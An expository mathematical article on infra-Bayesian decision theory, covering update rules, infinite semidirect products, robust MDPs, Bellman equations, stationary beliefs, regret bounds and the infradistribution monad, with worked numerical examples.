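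Economists met the same problem when they asked how an agent with a set of priors should plan over time. In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) call a set of distributions rectangular if it contains every combination of one member's one-step-ahead distribution with conditional distributions from any members. Every set contains the combinations whose parts all come from the same member, so a set fails to be rectangular only if it lacks some combinations that mix members. For two stages, a crisp belief over a finite space is rectangular exactly when it is splittable.

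Epstein and Schneider's main theorem concerns an agent that ranks plans by their lowest expected utility, both now and after each possible observation. Such an agent is dynamically consistent if, whenever two plans agree up to now and the agent would rank one at least as high whatever it learns next, it also ranks that plan at least as high now. They proved that, under some standard conditions, the agent is dynamically consistent if and only if its set of priors is rectangular and it updates each prior by Bayes' rule. Any choice of one-step-ahead sets generates exactly one rectangular set.

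Their example of what can go wrong uses the beliefs from the 90-ball urn, where red has probability 1/3 and green has a probability anywhere from 1/6 to 1/2. The agent first learns whether the ball is green and later learns its exact colour. It compares a bet on "red or green" with a bet on "blue or green".

| Situation | Red or green | Blue or green |
|---|---|---|
| Original set, before any news | 1/2 | 2/3 |
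| After learning that the ball is green | 1 | 1 |
| After learning that it isn't, with Bayes' rule applied to each prior | 2/5 | 1/3 |
| Smallest rectangular superset, before any news | 1/2 | 4/9 |

The agent initially prefers "blue or green", whose probability is known to be 2/3. Yet whatever it learns, it will then like "red or green" at least as much. Enlarging the set removes this inconsistency by reversing the original preference. The enlarged set includes a distribution that combines a 5/6 chance that the ball isn't green, which requires as many blue balls as possible, with a 2/3 chance of red among the other colours, which requires as few as possible. This gives red a probability of 5/9, although exactly 30 of the 90 balls are red.

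If the agent first learned whether the ball was red, no enlargement would be necessary. Red has probability 1/3, and the probability of green given "not red" ranges from 1/4 to 3/4, with no constraint linking it to another branch.

Epstein and Schneider concede that dynamic consistency is problematic in the urn, but argue that it is natural in many economic models, where beliefs about the next step are the starting point. They also distinguish the probability laws that an agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents its preferences. In robust control models, for instance, the possible laws may be those within a fixed relative entropy of a reference model. (Relative entropy measures how far one distribution diverges from another.) This set isn't rectangular, because a large divergence in one branch leaves less room for divergence in others. They would have the agent plan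 with the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which has the same one-step-ahead conditionals. They found no intuitive choice that enlarging the set would reverse, but couldn't rule one out.

*Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2005) brought rectangularity into sequential decision problems with uncertain transition probabilities. Rectangularity here means that an adversary who picks one transition distribution in some state at some time can still pick any allowed distribution later. One can then find the best policy by working backwards. An action's value is the lowest expected sum of its immediate reward and the next state's value, and a state's value is that of its best action. Without rectangularity, this calculation may give too low a value, because it lets the adversary combine choices that no single allowed model contains. Iyengar warns that the assumption isn't always appropriate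 and is particularly troublesome over infinite horizons.

### Updating on a likelihood

Kosoy and Appel's update rule keeps an agent following its plan without enlarging its set. The rule takes the belief h and two continuous functions, L and g. The likelihood L(x), between 0 and 1, is the chance that x produces the observation. The off-event value g(x), which must be bounded, is what the agent would receive at x if the observation did not occur.

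A payoff f that applies only after the observation extends to a payoff on the whole situation:

(f★g)(x) = L(x)·f(x) + (1 − L(x))·g(x).

The updated belief, written h|L here with g understood, gives f the value

(h|L)(f) = (h(f★g) − h(0★g)) / (h(1★g) − h(0★g)).

Subtracting h(0★g) gives the payoff 0 a value of 0, and the division gives the payoff 1 a value of 1. The denominator plays the role of the observation's probability, and the update is undefined if it is 0. Since the same subtraction and division apply to every f, the updated belief ranks payoffs as h ranked the extended ones.

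For a single probability distribution μ, the terms with g cancel and leave μ(L·f)/μ(L), which is Bayes' rule. With more than one distribution, they generally don't cancel, because Murphy may choose different distributions in the three places where h appears.

In the urn, suppose the agent learns that the ball isn't green. Both bets would have paid 1 on green, so g is 1 there. Extending a bet on red by g gives "red or green", which keeps its original value of 1/2, and extending a bet on blue gives "blue or green", which keeps its value of 2/3. The payoff 0★g pays 1 on green alone and is worth 1/6, while 1★g is worth 1. After the update, a bet on red is worth (1/2 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 0.4 and a bet on blue is worth (2/3 − 1/6)/(5/6) = 0.6, so the agent still prefers blue.

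In the set form, the update maps each a-measure (m, b) to one with measure L·m and offset b + ∫(1 − L)·g dm. It then subtracts h(0★g) from every offset and divides both the measures and the offsets by the denominator. Updating on L and then on L′ with the same g gives the same result as updating once on the product L·L′.

The rule for likelihoods follows from the simpler rule for events that either occur or don't. To derive it, one can treat L as a Markov kernel from X to the two outcomes "seen" and "not seen", form the semidirect product of h with this kernel, update on "seen" and project back to X.

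### The same observation with two off-event values

Suppose a coin's chance of heads, p, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. After the toss, a signal appears with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads and 0.3 if it landed tails. The signal appears, and we want the value of a bet on heads.

With g = 0, the bet extends to a payoff of 0.9 on heads and 0 on tails, which is worth 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The constant payoff 1 extends to 0.9 on heads and 0.3 on tails, which is worth 0.54, again at p = 0.4. The updated value is 0.36/0.54 = 0.667.

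With g = 1, the bet extends to 1 on heads and 0.7 on tails. Murphy's best choice is p = 0.4, which makes it worth 0.82. The payoff 0 extends to 0.1 on heads and 0.7 on tails, so his best choice is p = 0.6, which makes it worth 0.34. The payoff 1 extends to 1 everywhere, so it is worth 1. The updated value is (0.82 − 0.34)/(1 − 0.34) = 0.48/0.66 ≈ 0.727.

The two a-measures behind each updated belief explain the difference:

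| g | p | Weight on heads | Weight on tails | Offset | Bet on heads | Bet on tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.222 | 0 | 1 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.182 | 0.727 | 0.455 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.818 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.818 | 0.182 |

The signal has probability 0.54 if p = 0.4 and 0.66 if p = 0.6. With g = 0, a missing signal is the worst outcome for a bet that pays between 0 and 1, so Murphy gains by making the signal unlikely. We therefore divide by the smaller probability, 0.54, which gives the a-measure for p = 0.4 a total weight of 1.

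With g = 1, a missing signal is the best outcome, and the larger probability sets the scale. The a-measure for p = 0.4 now has a weight of 0.818 and an offset of 0.182, which adds to the agent's expected value because p = 0.4 gave a greater chance of no signal. This makes p = 0.4 a worse choice for Murphy, so the value of the bet on heads rises. The value of the bet on tails, for which he chooses p = 0.6, falls from 0.222 to 0.182.

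If an agent cares about what happens when the observation doesn't occur, its plan determines g. For an agent that doesn't care, Kosoy and Appel favour g = 1. With g = 0, the distributions that made the observation least likely tend to determine the values, even though the observation is evidence against them.

### Updating both stages

A belief that is already splittable remains so after an update, apart from one exception involving negative payoffs. This is Kosoy and Appel's Infra-Disintegration Theorem. Start with h⋉K, a likelihood L(x, y) and an off-event value g(x, y). For each x, let Lₓ and gₓ be the functions of y that remain when x is fixed. Define

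- α(x) = K(x)(1★gₓ) − K(x)(0★gₓ)
- β(x) = K(x)(0★gₓ)
- K′(x) = K(x)|Lₓ, with off-event value gₓ
- h′(f) = (h(α·f + β) − h(β)) / (h(α + β) − h(β)).

The theorem then says that (h⋉K)|L = h′⋉K′.

Here K′ updates the belief about y separately at each x, as if x were known. The denominator of that update is α(x), which measures how much the value at x depends on what happens after the observation. The value at x if the agent receives 0 after the observation is β(x). The update in K′(x) subtracts β(x) and divides by α(x), so h′ multiplies by α(x) and adds β(x) back before it applies h. If h is a single distribution, the β terms cancel, which leaves the rule for a prior with known weights, but they needn't cancel with an infraprior.

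The proof in *LBIT Proofs 5* rests on one identity. Rearranging the definition of K′(x) gives

α(x)·K′(x)(f(x, ·)) + β(x) = K(x)(f(x, ·)★gₓ).

Applying h to the right side gives (h⋉K)(f★g), the first term in the update of the joint belief. The left side has the form required by h′, so h′⋉K′ gives f the same updated value.

For example, in the game where the coin's chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6, the player wins with probability 0.5 to 0.8 after heads and 0.1 to 0.3 after tails. Suppose we learn that she won but not how the coin landed. With g = 0, α is 0.5 at heads and 0.1 at tails, and β is 0. A bet on heads is worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 before normalisation. Dividing by 0.26, the lowest chance of a win, gives an updated value of about 0.77.

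In the second stage of this example, a win is the only result left. A guaranteed gain of 1 is still worth 1 under K′, but a guaranteed loss of 1 is worth −0.8/0.5 = −1.6 after heads and −0.3/0.1 = −3 after tails. The loss is magnified because Murphy now makes the win as likely as possible, while the normalisation divides by the win's lowest probability. The smallest Lipschitz bounds are therefore 1.6 and 3, even though K had a bound of 1.

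Updating generally divides a Lipschitz bound for K(x) by α(x). If α gets arbitrarily close to 0, the updated beliefs may have no common bound, in which case K′ fails the first condition on infrakernels. For example, suppose x is a natural number n and the observation has a probability somewhere from 1/n² to 1/n. With g = 0, α(n) is 1/n², and a guaranteed loss of 1 is worth −n under K′(n). The joint belief is still well behaved, because h′ multiplies this value by 1/n² before applying h. Similarly, an unbounded function can have a finite expected value if its largest values are improbable enough.

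K′ meets the other two conditions wherever α is positive. On any compact set of such inputs, α has a positive minimum, so dividing by α scales values up by at most a constant factor. The inputs where α is positive form an open subset of X. This subset is itself a Polish space, so h′ and K′ don't need to be defined outside it.

*LBIT Proofs 5* states the theorem for all continuous payoffs, but if α(x) = 0 for some input x, the formulas are guaranteed to work only for nonnegative payoffs. Suppose a fair coin decides between two inputs. At the first, the observation is certain, and at the second, nobody knows whether it will occur. With g = 0, α is 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, so h′⋉K′ ignores the second. This is right for gains, since Murphy prevents the observation at the second input and the agent receives nothing. But if the payoff after the observation is a loss, Murphy lets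 the observation occur. If the payoff is f₁ at the first input and f₂ at the second, directly updating the joint belief gives the value f₁ + min(f₂, 0), whereas the theorem's formulas give f₁.

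## Repeated transitions and environments an agent acts in

A finite list of infrakernels can be combined into a single infrakernel, but many processes never end. For these, Kosoy and Appel's infinite semidirect product combines an infinite sequence of infrakernels into one belief about the whole sequence of outcomes. This lets one describe an environment in which an agent acts repeatedly and calculate a policy's worst-case value.

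### Running transitions for ever

Let the infrakernel Kₙ map the history (x₀, …, xₙ) to a belief about xₙ₊₁. Combining the first n kernels gives a kernel Fₙ from x₀ to joint beliefs about x₁, …, xₙ. A payoff f on infinite sequences also depends on later points, so Fₙ can't be applied to it directly.

Kosoy and Appel's solution is to cut f off. Choose a nonempty compact set Cᵢ of values for each xᵢ, and let fₙ(x₁, …, xₙ) be the lowest value that f takes when the later points range over their compact sets. Fₙ can value fₙ, and the infinite product is the limit:

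F∞(x₀)(f) = limit of Fₙ(x₀)(fₙ) as n grows.

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin forever, and each toss has a chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6, regardless of earlier tosses. A bet pays 1/2 if the first toss lands heads, plus 1/4 if the second does, plus 1/8 if the third does, and so on. If every Cᵢ contains both sides, the worst continuation after toss n is all tails, and the cut-off bet is worth 0.4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ). If every Cᵢ contains only heads, the only continuation is all heads, which adds 1/2ⁿ to that value. Both values approach 0.4 as n grows, the first from below and the second from above.

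The limit does not depend on the compact sets. A continuous f is uniformly continuous on a product of compact sets, so for large n it hardly changes when only the points after the nth change. To show that the values converge, we can choose each Cᵢ so that it almost determines the belief about xᵢ, with errors that halve from stage to stage and add up to at most ε. Replacing the worst continuation with the kernels' beliefs then lowers the value by at most 4ε times the largest absolute value of f. Since the values are bounded and never fall more than this amount below an earlier value, their limit superior and limit inferior differ by at most the same amount. This holds for every ε > 0, so the values converge.

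Minimising over a whole space instead of a compact set can turn a continuous payoff into a discontinuous one, and infradistributions assign values only to continuous payoffs. For example, let x lie between 0 and 1, let y be a natural number, and let f(x, y) be the larger of 0 and 1 − xy. The lowest value over all y is 1 at x = 0 and 0 at every other x, so it is discontinuous at x = 0. If y ranges over a finite set, the minimum is continuous.

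If every Kₙ is C-additive, the infinite product also has the right projections. Suppose f depends only on x₁, …, xₙ. Cutting f off at stage n or later does not change it, and every later kernel is applied to a constant, which it returns unchanged. The infinite product therefore assigns f the value Fₙ(x₀)(f). If the kernels are also all homogeneous, all crisp or all sharp, the infinite product has the same property.

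The payoff f must be continuous, which means a long enough initial segment nearly determines its value. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, but the long-run fraction of heads isn't, because the tosses after any initial segment can give it any value from 0 to 1.

### Why constants must keep their value

C-additivity secures the projections, and without it the limit of repeated transitions can fail to be Lipschitz or fail to exist. Suppose every step uses the belief min(2μ(f), 1), which sends a constant c to min(2c, 1). A guaranteed payoff of 1/16 is worth 1/8 after one step, 1/4 after two, 1/2 after three and 1 after four. Every positive constant eventually reaches 1, while 0 stays at 0, so the limit has no Lipschitz bound. A guaranteed loss of 1/16 doubles at every step, so it has no limit.

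When payoffs must lie in [0, 1], preserving constants isn't enough to guarantee a Lipschitz bound in the limit. The harmonic mean of the payoffs on heads and tails preserves constants. If it is applied to 20 tosses in a row, with a payoff of 0 if all land heads and 1 otherwise, working back from the last toss gives 0 at every stage, because the harmonic mean of 0 and 1 is 0. But if the payoff on 20 heads rises to 0.001, the value rises to about 0.999, because each step back nearly doubles a small value. With more tosses, an even smaller change in the payoff has the same effect, so again no Lipschitz bound holds in the limit.

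Appel later proved the theorem for kernels that are 1-Lipschitz and never lower the value of a constant. The proof still needs shared compact almost-supports, but lower semicontinuity replaces pointwise convergence. In the [0, 1] version, the kernels must also preserve the constant 1. The harmonic mean does this but isn't 1-Lipschitz. For infradistributions on all bounded functions, these conditions on constants amount to C-additivity again. The new theorem is more general because it also covers functionals that aren't normalised, including one that represents a contradiction.

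### Environments and policies

A Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly. At each step the agent sees a state s and takes an action a, and the next state follows a probability distribution that depends only on s and a. An infra-MDP replaces this distribution with a credal set T(s, a), given by a crisp infrakernel T, and an infradistribution describes the starting state.

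Suppose a machine is in either good or bad condition. Each day, a good machine stays good with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and a bad one becomes good with probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Such intervals can arise when a model merges states. If a good machine stays good with probability 0.9 when new and 0.7 when worn, an agent that doesn't distinguish new from worn can use the interval from 0.7 to 0.9 for both.

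Brittany Gelb's sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* uses this kind of merging to approximate a large MDP with a smaller model. Murphy's options in the smaller model include whatever the real process does, so any worst-case guarantee for a policy in that model also holds in the full MDP. Gelb writes "supra-MDP" rather than "infra-MDP" because the agent minimises losses, so every minimum over a credal set becomes a maximum.

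In an infra-POMDP (the PO stands for "partially observable"), the agent sees only an observation. The kernel takes each state and action to a joint belief about the next state and the next observation. A policy π chooses each action from the actions and observations so far. Unrolling the model takes three steps:

1. For each n, combine π with T. Given the states and observations so far, π determines the action a, and T(sₙ, a) is the belief about the next state and observation.
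2. Take the infinite semidirect product of these kernels with the starting belief. This gives a belief about the entire sequence of states and observations.
3. Project away the states. This leaves a belief Θ(π) about the history, the infinite sequence of actions and observations.

The map Θ from policies to beliefs about histories is a belief function. An agent with this model picks the policy π for which Θ(π) assigns the highest value to the agent's utility function.

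### What unrolling can produce

A belief function is causal if what happens depends on the agent's actions alone. In the crisp case, a causal belief function comes from a set of environments from which Murphy picks. Each environment gives a probability distribution for the next observation after every history and action. Unrolling an infra-POMDP as defined above always gives a causal belief function, because each of Murphy's plans for choosing transitions amounts to an environment. Conversely, every crisp causal belief function comes from some crisp infra-POMDP, whose hidden state can record the environment and the history so far.

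Other belief functions let the outcome depend on the policy. In Newcomb's problem, a perfect predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can also take a second box containing $1,000. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* models this with a hidden state that contains the predicted policy. Murphy picks the prediction, and if the agent acts against it, the kernel returns a contradiction, which counts as the best possible outcome for the agent.

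Murphy therefore never gains from a prediction that the agent will prove wrong. If the agent takes both boxes, Murphy predicts this and the agent gets $1,000. If the agent takes only the closed box, Murphy has to predict that, and the agent gets $1 million.

In this model, beliefs are sets of measures whose total weight is at most 1, and the missing weight is the probability of a contradiction. A contradiction has a loss of 0, which corresponds to a reward of 1 when rewards range from 0 to 1, so a measure of weight λ becomes an a-measure with b = 1 − λ. When a contradiction is certain, λ = 0 and b = 1. This belief gives even a reward of 0 a value of 1, so it isn't an infradistribution, but it meets the conditions of Appel's later theorem.

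Kernels that can return contradictions produce pseudocausal belief functions, in which the agent's policy matters only because it makes some histories inconsistent. This is not enough for some prediction problems, such as Newcomb's problem with the closed box made transparent, where the predictor fills that box only if it predicts that the agent would take it alone on seeing it full. Even if the agent would do so, Murphy can predict the opposite. The box is then empty, so the agent never sees it full and never does anything that contradicts the prediction. In the model, this policy is worth at most $1,000, although it earns $1 million against a perfect predictor.

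An acausal belief function can represent the transparent version because it lets the outcome depend on the policy in any way, including on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. Unrolling produces such a function only if the starting belief already depends on the policy. Gelb's sequence gives pseudocausality as the condition under which the best policy in the unrolled model carries over to the original problem.

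### The Bellman equation

If the kernel is crisp, there is no need to evaluate the infinite product directly. Suppose there are no actions for now, K is the transition kernel, the agent receives a reward r(s) in state s, and each reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, for some γ below 1. Let V(s) be the worst-case value of the total discounted reward from s. The total is r(s) + γG, where G is the total as counted from the next step. A crisp belief satisfies h(af + c) = a·h(f) + c, so we can pull out both r(s) and γ. From the next state s′ onwards the process is the same as one that starts at s′, so G contributes K(s)(V). This gives the Bellman equation

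V(s) = r(s) + γ·K(s)(V).

Changing V by at most d changes the right side by at most γd, so the equation has exactly one bounded solution, and repeated substitution converges to it from any starting guess.

For the machine, let the reward be 1 on each day that it is good and 0 otherwise, and let γ be 0.8. Good is worth more than bad, so Murphy picks the lowest chance of good each time:

V(good) = 1 + 0.8 × (0.7·V(good) + 0.3·V(bad))

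V(bad) = 0.8 × (0.2·V(good) + 0.8·V(bad)).

The second equation gives V(bad) = (4/9)·V(good), and substituting this into the first gives V(good) = 3 and V(bad) = 4/3. If Murphy tried to help instead, the values would be 13/3 and 8/3. If the machine starts in good condition with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, Murphy picks 0.4, and the total value is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 4/3 = 2.

Cutting the payoff off, as in the definition of the infinite product, gives the same answer. The worst continuation is a machine that stays bad for ever and earns nothing, so only the first n rewards count:

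| Rewards counted | Start good | Start bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 2.79 | 1.12 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 1.31 |
| All | 3 | 1.33 |

With offsets, one can no longer factor out γ. Suppose that a good machine stays good unless Murphy breaks it permanently, in which case the agent receives 0.5 as compensation. This belief, min(f(good), f(bad) + 0.5), is C-additive but not homogeneous. On day 0, the later rewards from a machine that stays good add up to 4, so Murphy breaks it, and the starting state is worth 1.5. By day 10, discounting has reduced the later rewards to about 0.43, which is less than the compensation, so he leaves the machine alone. The value of a good machine now depends on the day, even when measured in that day's own units, so no single V satisfies the equation.

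### Choosing actions

When the agent can act, each state is worth as much as its best action:

V(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γ·T(s, a)(V).

Suppose the agent can repair a bad machine at a cost of 0.3, after which the machine is good the next day with a probability between 0.5 and 1. If the agent always repairs a bad machine, the worst-case value rises from 3 to about 3.14 for a good machine and from 1.33 to about 1.60 for a bad one. Repair raises the worst-case probability that a bad machine is good the next day from 0.2 to 0.5. With a discount factor of 0.8, this increase is worth 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.24 times the difference in value between a good and a bad machine. That difference is about 1.55, so the gain is about 0.37, which exceeds the repair cost.

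If the process ends after a fixed number of days, the best policy may depend on how many days are left. With two days left, a good machine tomorrow is worth only 1 more than a bad one, so a repair gains 0.24 and isn't worth 0.3. A repair is worthwhile when three or more days are left. Working backwards from the last day finds the best policy, provided the worst distribution in each credal set can be found efficiently. Finding the worst distribution is easy if every credal set has finitely many corners.

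When the time horizon is infinite and the discount factor is fixed, some optimal policy depends only on the current state. *Proof Section to Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* derives this from the fact that switching to the policy that is optimal for the current state never increases the worst-case expected loss. The proof starts with any optimal policy and makes this switch at step 0, then at step 1, and so on. In the limit, the agent chooses the same action every time it reaches the same state.

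### Stationary beliefs

Repeating the transition without discounting gives the belief about the machine in the distant future. Suppose its chance of being good today lies between l and u. Without repairs, the lowest chance tomorrow is 0.7l + 0.2(1 − l) = 0.2 + 0.5l, and the highest is 0.9u + 0.4(1 − u) = 0.4 + 0.5u. If the machine is certainly good at the start, the interval becomes [0.7, 0.9], then [0.55, 0.85], and approaches [0.4, 0.8]. If nothing is known about its initial state, the interval becomes [0.2, 0.9], then [0.3, 0.85], and approaches the same limit. The belief [0.4, 0.8] is stationary because pushing it through the kernel leaves it unchanged.

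The range for the chance of good settles to [0.4, 0.8], but Murphy can keep moving the chance up and down within that range forever. In an ordinary Markov chain that approaches a stationary distribution, the chance of each state itself settles.

Kosoy and Appel proved a general theorem for crisp infrakernels K from a Polish space X to itself. Give X a metric in which no two points are more than 1 apart. The distance between two probability distributions is then the largest difference between their expected values for any payoff that lies between −1 and 1 and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The Hausdorff distance between two sets of distributions is the farthest that any member of either set is from the other set. If some c < 1 satisfies

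distance between K(x) and K(x′) ≤ c × distance between x and x′

for all x and x′, then K has exactly one stationary crisp belief. Repeatedly applying K to any crisp belief converges to it.

This holds because pushing two crisp beliefs through K multiplies the distance between them by at most c, so Banach's fixed-point theorem applies to the space of crisp beliefs. For the machine, with good and bad at distance 1, the intervals [0.7, 0.9] and [0.2, 0.4] are 0.5 apart, so c = 0.5. This is why the errors in l and u halved at each step.

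The theorem also covers infinite spaces. Suppose a counter goes up by 1 each day but resets to 0 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3. If any two different numbers are at distance 1, the next distributions from any two starting points can share a weight of at least 0.1 on 0, so c = 0.9. In the stationary belief, the counter is at 0 with a probability between 0.1 and 0.3, and the probability that it is at least n is at most 0.9ⁿ.

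A process that moves around a fixed loop fails the condition because states reached from different starting points never get closer together. If another process brings them closer only after several steps, one can compose those steps into a single kernel and apply the theorem to it.

### The least fixed point

On a compact space, Appel also defined a fixed point that doesn't need a contraction. The construction starts with total ignorance and applies K repeatedly. The first application shrinks the set of possible distributions or leaves it unchanged, and because pushforward preserves the order of beliefs, so does every later one. The intersection of all these sets is fix(K), the least informative belief that K leaves unchanged. This is a case of Kleene's fixed-point theorem, which computer scientists use to give meaning to recursive programs.

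For the machine, fix(K) is [0.4, 0.8]. If K is an ordinary function, fix(K) is total ignorance over the points that remain possible after any number of applications of the function. If that function is a contraction, only its unique fixed point remains.

Appel wrote that if a Markov chain has only one stationary distribution, fix(K) is that distribution, but this is false for periodic chains. A chain that always switches between two states has only one stationary distribution, which gives each state probability 1/2. Switching also leaves total ignorance about the state unchanged, so fix(K) is total ignorance.

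A small change in K can cause a large change in fix(K). Let X be a square, and let Kₙ move every point 1/n of the way to the centre. For every n, repeated application shrinks the square towards its centre, so fix(Kₙ) is certainty about the centre. As n grows, the Kₙ converge to the identity, whose least fixed point is total ignorance over the square. A payoff of 1 at the centre that falls to 0 at the corners is worth 1 under every fix(Kₙ) but 0 under total ignorance. The contraction theorem doesn't rule this out, because the contraction factor 1 − 1/n approaches 1.

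Appel did prove a weaker form of continuity, called Scott continuity. If the kernels become steadily more informative and K is their supremum, then fix(K) is the supremum of their least fixed points. The kernels in the square aren't ordered this way, because each sends a point to a different place.

### Robust MDPs and imprecise Markov chains

The Bellman equation above is also the one for robust MDPs, which Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui studied in 2005. A crisp infra-MDP is a robust MDP with closed convex sets and rectangular uncertainty, so Murphy can make a new choice at every step.

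According to Aryal and colleagues, the two theories differ mainly in how they represent uncertainty. Robust MDPs usually assume a fixed model that doesn't depend on the policy, with uncertain transitions or rewards. Infradistributions add offsets and an update rule. The offsets matter only in infra-POMDPs, because an agent that sees the state can adopt T(s, a) as its next belief.

Without actions, a crisp infrakernel on a finite set of states gives an imprecise Markov chain, a term from imprecise probability. For payoffs that depend on finitely many steps, one computes lower expectations backwards from the last step, as in marginal extension. An imprecise Markov chain can also describe an ordinary chain whose transition probabilities are fixed but unknown. Under that interpretation, the lower expectations can differ from those computed backwards, as they can for two tosses of a coin of unknown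 bias.

If a machine starts in good condition, a bet that it will be good tomorrow and bad the day after is worth 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 when Murphy chooses the probability afresh each day. The bet is worth 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 when the same unknown probability applies on both days. The discounted rewards are worth 3 and 4/3 in both cases, because the worst choice is the same every day.

### Learning an unknown environment

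All these calculations assume the agent knows the credal sets. Learning them raises a difficulty that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't have, because the data may come from a different member of the set each time.

Much work on learning in robust MDPs avoids this by assuming that the agent trains in a simulation and that the real process stays within a certain distance of it. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) studied agents that learn from the real process. In each of T rounds, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation, which determines a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action, and the true model belongs to a known class. The environment can pick any distribution from M(a), and its choice may depend on all previous rounds.

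The agent's benchmark is the best reward it could guarantee if it knew M. Let v(M) be the highest worst-case expected reward of any action. The regret against M is

T·v(M) − expected total reward,

for the worst environment consistent with M. Regret is often measured against the best action in hindsight, but this doesn't work here, because some families of robust MDPs then have a regret that grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

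Several models can be true at once. If a machine's chance of staying good is always between 0.8 and 0.9, then the models with intervals [0.7, 0.9] and [0.8, 0.9] are both true. An agent with low regret against every model in its class does nearly as well as the most favourable true model guarantees, so it can benefit from an environment that is less adverse than its broadest model allows.

Appel and Kosoy's method for estimating the model works like a prediction market. Each model has a bettor, which gains wealth if the model is true and the market's predictions are far from the model's credal sets. The algorithm sets the predictions so that total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can therefore profit forever, which limits how often the predictions can be far from a true model's credal sets.

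Predictions can be too optimistic even when they lie within the right credal set. Suppose a true model guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 for some action, and the actual reward is always 0.8. A market that keeps predicting 0.9 is consistent with the model but overestimates the reward every time. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor, which profits whenever the predicted rewards are too high.

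To choose an action, the algorithm balances low regret against information that would distinguish the current estimate from other models. Appel and Kosoy measure the difficulty of this trade-off with the decision-estimation coefficient, which depends on a tolerance ε. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the estimation errors grow slower than T, the regret is at most of order Tᵖ for some p below 1. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, no algorithm achieves this. These results show whether such learning is possible, but they don't give the best rate because the upper and lower bounds on regret don't match.

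The framework covers robust MDPs that restart after each episode. One round is then an entire episode, the action is a policy for that episode, and the observation is everything that happens in it. For S states, A actions and T episodes of length H, the regret is at most of order

H·√(S³AT),

up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes that the environment can always hold the expected reward from the rest of the episode to at most 1. The best earlier bound was of order H²·(SAT²)^(1/3), without that assumption, which accounts for one of its factors of H.

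The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states. If we remove the extra factor of H and ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once T exceeds S⁷A. That threshold is 256 episodes with 2 states and 2 actions, and 40 million with 10 states and 4 actions.

The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient. Appel and Kosoy leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can achieve regret proportional to √T, with a factor polynomial in H, S and A. Such an algorithm exists for two-player zero-sum games if the agent can see its opponent's moves. In an infra-MDP, the agent would have to see which distribution Murphy picked, but it normally sees only the state drawn from that distribution.

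Implementations have covered only simpler problems so far. Aryal and colleagues built an agent that chooses the better policy in Newcomb's problem, where agents based on classical decision theories do worse, but their agent doesn't yet have to plan through repeated transitions.

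## The infradistribution monad and its Kleisli category

Mixtures, infrapriors and chained transitions all use the same formula, h(x ↦ K(x)(f)). Infradistributions with this formula form a monad. The monad laws guarantee that a chain of transitions gives the same result however we group its steps.

### Ordinary probability as a monad

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow from X to Y and an arrow from Y to Z compose into an arrow from X to Z. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Polish spaces and the continuous functions between them form a category. A functor sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows in a way that preserves composition and identities. For example, the functor P sends each space X to the space PX of probability distributions over X, and each continuous function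 to the pushforward along it.

A monad is a functor with two extra maps, the unit and flattening. For P, the unit sends each point x to certainty about x, and flattening turns a distribution over distributions into a single distribution. nLab's *monads of probability, measures, and valuations* gives an example with two coins, one fair and the other with heads on both sides. If we draw one of them at random and toss it, our uncertainty about which coin we drew is a distribution over distributions. Flattening averages the two chances of heads, which gives 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1 = 3/4. In general, if M is a distribution over distributions τ, its flattened version gives a set A the probability

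∫ τ(A) dM(τ).

This formula appears in nLab's *Giry monad* entry. The monad is named after Michèle Giry, who published a categorical account of probability in 1982. William Lawvere had described the category of random maps in 1962, in an appendix that was classified at the time.

The essay *Uncertainty in all its flavours* treats every monad as a kind of uncertainty. On this reading, a monad specifies what counts as a belief about X, which belief represents certainty, and how a belief about beliefs collapses into a belief.

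### Unit, bind and flattening for infradistributions

The unit for infradistributions is again certainty, now written as a functional:

unit(x)(f) = f(x).

Programmers usually describe a monad in terms of bind, which takes a belief and a kernel and returns a new belief. Here it is the pushforward through an infrakernel:

bind(h, K)(f) = h(x ↦ K(x)(f)).

Flattening takes a belief B about which belief over X is right, and returns a belief over X:

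flatten(B)(f) = B(k ↦ k(f)).

The variable k ranges over □X, and k(f) is the value of the payoff f if k is the right belief. For the dealer with two coins, B might give the belief for the first coin a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 of being right. Flattening B then gives the infraprior for the toss.

Bind and flattening can each be defined in terms of the other. Flattening is bind with the identity map on □X as its kernel, viewed as a kernel from □X to X. Conversely, we can compute bind(h, K) by treating K as an ordinary function from X to □Y, pushing h forward along it and flattening the result.

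### Checking the three laws

The left unit law states that if we are certain of x and then apply K, the result is K(x). To check it, we apply the definition of bind and then that of the unit:

bind(unit(x), K)(f) = unit(x)(y ↦ K(y)(f)) = K(x)(f).

The right unit law states that a transition which leaves every point where it is also leaves every belief unchanged:

bind(h, unit)(f) = h(x ↦ unit(x)(f)) = h(x ↦ f(x)) = h(f).

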